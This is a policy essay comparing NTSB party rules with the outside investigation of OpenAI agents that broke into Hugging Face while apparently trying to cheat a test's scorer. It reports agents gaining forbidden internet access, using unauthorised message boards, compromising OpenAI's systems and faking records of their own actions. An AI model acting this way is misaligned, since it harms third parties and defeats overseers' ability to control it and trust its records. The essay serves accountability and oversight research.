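When the Board removes a party, it loses that party's volunteers. That loss did little harm to the Jackson Hole investigation. Three months after American's removal, the automatic speedbrakes on the same aircraft again failed to deploy. Investigators then took the mechanism apart and found a badly secured pin, a manufacturing defect that earlier tests had missed. The Board listed the defect among the causes when it finished its report in June 2012. It still had help from people who knew the aircraft and the airline, at Boeing, the FAA, the Transport Workers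 Union and the union of American's pilots. The Board has no such substitutes when it removes the only company that understands a system.

The record of sanctions does not show whether the threat of removal keeps parties quiet. The controllers' union, Tesla and Boeing all repeated their offence after a warning. UPS complained that the Board had reprimanded it unfairly for setting the facts straight and defending its brand, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. But a company that stays quiet for fear of removal doesn't make the news. Five sanctioned parties besides Tesla is a small number for an agency with so many cases, though many of the others presumably had nothing they badly wanted to say.

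The threat of removal probably works on companies that need the evidence and expect to deal with the Board for decades. It is unlikely to restrain a company that values publicity more than access, since removal frees that company to speak. Tesla claimed to have left by choice so that it could speak publicly. The Board could make removal a harsher penalty by excluding an offender from all its investigations at once, but it would then lose that company's help in all of them.

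Slow investigations make the problem worse. The National Academies observed that parties sometimes try to win over public opinion during the long wait for a finding of probable cause. If the Board published verified facts sooner, companies would have less to gain from breaking the rules, and the public could check the companies' claims against those facts.

### Ford and Tesla in 2026

The Board has since completed investigations of two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. In early 2024, Ford cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. On 31 March 2026 the NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system had contributed to both crashes. Ford's driver monitoring could not reliably distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at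 a phone held in the same line of sight. Drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and set the cruise control to as much as 20 mph above the speed limit.

That announcement does not name the parties, so it does not show whether Ford was one. If Ford did take part, that did not stop the Board from criticising BlueCruise and addressing recommendations to Ford directly. The Board also found that no federal rule requires these systems to record data during a crash. Manufacturers often lack the information they need to report a crash, and in those cases even a fully cooperative party can give investigators little.

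Tesla's role in a newer case is also uncertain. On 19 June 2026 a Model 3 crashed at high speed into a house near Houston, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told authorities he had been using driver assistance. On 22 June Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached 73 mph, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026).

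The NTSB opened its investigation two days after that post. It named the county sheriff's office as its partner and did not say whether Tesla would be a party. Even if Tesla joined, its promise to stay silent would have come too late to stop the post, because a party agreement binds a company only once its representative signs it.

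## Should AI developers take part in investigations of their own incidents?

AI developers have to take part, because nobody else can reconstruct what their models did. It is harder to decide who should be in charge. When AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) run by OpenAI attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI led the investigation and invited outsiders to examine part of it. This is nearly the reverse of the party system, in which the NTSB leads the investigation and invites companies to take part.

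### The Hugging Face investigations

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

According to its 37-page technical report, OpenAI investigated the incident itself and brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. On 26 August, the day that report was published, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

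The three-person outside team spent six days at OpenAI and described its terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

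Wijk and colleagues had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to answer questions about the data and then to fill gaps in it. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI added almost 1,200 by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. The team say they significantly expanded and revised their report after each return. OpenAI doesn't seem to have been hiding anything, but a developer's reasonable guess about which records matter can still give investigators a partial picture, and this team learned that only because OpenAI let them return.

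The team could not run the model behind most of the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI's own researchers could not use the model either. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to ask for any further data.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. Almost everything the team reviewed dated from 7 July or later, which may be why Fortune gave the period as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then, and the transcripts support Hugging Face's report that it cut the agents off that day. But the investigation did not cover agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own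 systems after 13 July.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. OpenAI asked for the question about the test. The investigators left out some of the most important questions, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

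It also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. METR wants outside investigators to be able to do this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would search the training data to see how often similar incidents had occurred and, ideally, run experiments that remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

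### How this compares with the party system

| | NTSB party system | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry? | The Board | OpenAI, which also set the dates |
| Who can compel evidence? | The Board, by subpoena if necessary | Neither group; they could only ask |
| Who writes the analysis? | Board staff, without the company | The outside team, with comments from OpenAI; OpenAI also wrote its own report |
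| Who controls publication? | The Board | OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not the general scope and terms |
| What if the company speaks first? | It may lose party status | OpenAI gave its account three weeks earlier, and the work continued |

The outside team came closest to the NTSB's independence in writing its own analysis, but it still changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's comments. Wijk and colleagues also say they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Their admission is good evidence that investigators lose some independence when they need an invitation. The NTSB also has reasons to stay on good terms with companies, but it can investigate without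 being invited.

OpenAI's redactions look fairly modest. The team's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The team says that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the team's conclusions.

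On 5 August, the day the team returned for its second visit, OpenAI presented its own account of the incident at Black Hat, a security conference. The presentation covered events that the team had no permission to investigate, and the team did not check its claims. A party to an NTSB investigation would have risked removal for giving such a presentation.

There is still a good case for letting an AI developer speak early. OpenAI's presentation disclosed the earlier message boards and the continuing compromise of its systems, which the outside report could not cover. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026, *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*). If both companies had been parties under NTSB-style rules, they would have needed permission to publish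 much of this. Unlike a crash, a cyberattack may still be going on when investigators arrive, and other companies may need to check their systems. An investigator of AI incidents would probably have to let companies publish warnings at once and restrict only their claims about causes and blame.

### What developers now let outsiders publish

Since the incident, Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators mainly assess risks rather than investigate incidents, but their contracts show what terms developers will accept when no law requires them to.

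Anthropic's terms for METR have improved. Under an older agreement, Anthropic could veto the publication of a METR review and redact any part of it, although it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In October 2026 it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The comparison with bank examiners is generous to Anthropic, because examiners have legal authority, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent.

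Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, said that Anthropic would not be able to silence the evaluators. This has proved true of their conclusions much more than of their evidence. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the assessment, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was at least able to disclose the redactions and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

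Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a better reason for secrecy than most carmakers have, because people worried about the pace of AI might also want that information kept private. But Anthropic decides what counts as confidential, whereas the NTSB has the final say over a company's trade secrets.

OpenAI's agreements are more restrictive. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors already included time to fix findings before publication.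 Delaying publication makes sense for an exploitable security flaw but is harder to justify for a finding that is merely embarrassing.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may not publish results about internal-only models. The model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, so an assessor on Transluce's terms could not have published findings about it. METR and Redwood did publish findings about it in August, which suggests that OpenAI will concede more after a public incident than in routine work.

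Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. NTSB investigators, by contrast, can question anyone with relevant knowledge and don't need the employer to vouch for the answer. Apollo's restriction matters more if employees are nervous about speaking. Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes, and they consider this telling.

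Both assessors can disclose limits on their work. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Apollo can explain publicly how limits on its work affected its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential to the pilot. These rights let readers see that evidence is missing, but they don't give the assessor that evidence. By December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

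Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but thought it had retreated from Altman's pledge. A developer can narrow a voluntary promise in this way without breaking the law.

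### Should the law create an investigator?

Some people want an AI version of the NTSB. In the Guardian in September 2026, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for such a body, with subpoena power. GovAI has published a brief on independent investigations, and a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in November 2026 proposes a review board for cyber and AI incidents. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for claiming credit for an independent investigation on very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted developers to give a neutral third party "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence, or the law to compel them to do so after sufficiently severe incidents.

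Subpoena power would get investigators the transcripts, but METR and Redwood also needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled them. The developer would therefore still need a role much like a party's, in which its engineers help establish the facts and someone else interprets those facts.

Nguyen and colleagues worry about a different kind of company influence. They argue that investigators who start with a model's behaviour, and ask why an agent "went rogue", risk building the company's defence for it, and should start instead with the people who designed the system and decided how to run it. They treat the incident as a conventional failure of operational and technical safeguards, for which companies can be held accountable.

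Their timeline supports them. On 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access, but did not shut anything down. After a monitoring alert on 27 June, staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A more serious alert came on 5 July, and OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. It confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July, but found a copy still active on 29 July, the day it agreed terms with METR and Redwood.

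Several of these decisions fell within the dates that METR and Redwood could examine, but none of the seven questions was about whether OpenAI had decided well. This is a serious gap, which the outside report acknowledges. Still, studying a model's behaviour doesn't have to shield the company from criticism. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often started looking for ways to cheat because the test had given them impossible tasks. This is partly a finding about the test, and therefore about the people who chose to run it. In the Mountain View case, the NTSB worked out what Autopilot had done in the last ten seconds before the crash and also criticised how Tesla monitored drivers. An investigator of AI incidents could likewise examine both the model's behaviour and the company's decisions, provided the developer doesn't write the questions.

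One argument against a new body is that other authorities are already investigating. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and state attorneys general. Some of the attorneys general are acting jointly, while those of Alabama, California, Florida and Montana are acting alone. California's has served an investigative subpoena. If the incident was an ordinary failure of safeguards, as Nguyen and colleagues argue, ordinary enforcement may be enough. A new agency would also have to hire scarce experts. Without them it would depend heavily on the developers, as RAND warned that the NTSB depended on its parties. The voluntary approach was also quick, with METR and Redwood starting work nine days after OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. Companies might volunteer less to an agency with legal powers.

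These objections are reasonable, but enforcement has a different purpose. An attorney general looks for violations of the law, so a company under investigation has good reason to let its lawyers decide what its engineers say. The NTSB does not determine liability, so companies can be candid with somewhat less risk. No AI body yet combines that separation from blame with the power to compel evidence. The speed of the voluntary approach is also only limited reassurance, because OpenAI was not obliged to invite anyone.

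### Where the comparison with crashes breaks down

Police and investigators can reach the wreckage of a road crash, but the transcripts of an AI incident and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) usually sit on the developer's computers. Only the developer can run the model again. In one way this is better evidence than wreckage, because investigators could put the same model through the same situation many times. To do that, they need the developer's permission or a legal power to require access, and somebody has to preserve the model in a usable state. OpenAI may have been right to lock its model away, but that also stopped the outside team from testing it.

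The agents can also tamper with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues estimated that agents had faked the record of their own actions in over 7% of the transcripts. The examples they found were small, obvious experiments, and they saw no agent successfully delete its past record. They could not rule out that some agents had done so, especially after 13 July, when the agents had compromised more of OpenAI's systems.

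There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that it made errors they took some time to notice. They could not rule out that it had lied to them. This dependence is stranger than the NTSB's reliance on Tesla to interpret Tesla's data. A public investigator would benefit from having models from more than one developer and its own computers to run them on.

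Unlike the victims of a typical Tesla crash, Hugging Face was a technology company that had its own records and published its own timeline. OpenAI's account of the attack therefore had to fit that evidence. An incident entirely inside a developer's systems, such as the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, would lack this check.

People in the AI debate cite the NTSB as a model, but they seem to have made little or no use of Tesla's removal in their arguments, so applying it to AI is inference. A developer expelled from an investigation would keep its logs, its model and its ability to run experiments, and could publish its own account, so it would have even less to lose than Tesla did. The threat of expulsion would give the investigator very little leverage unless the investigator could also compel the developer to hand over the evidence and keep the model available for testing.
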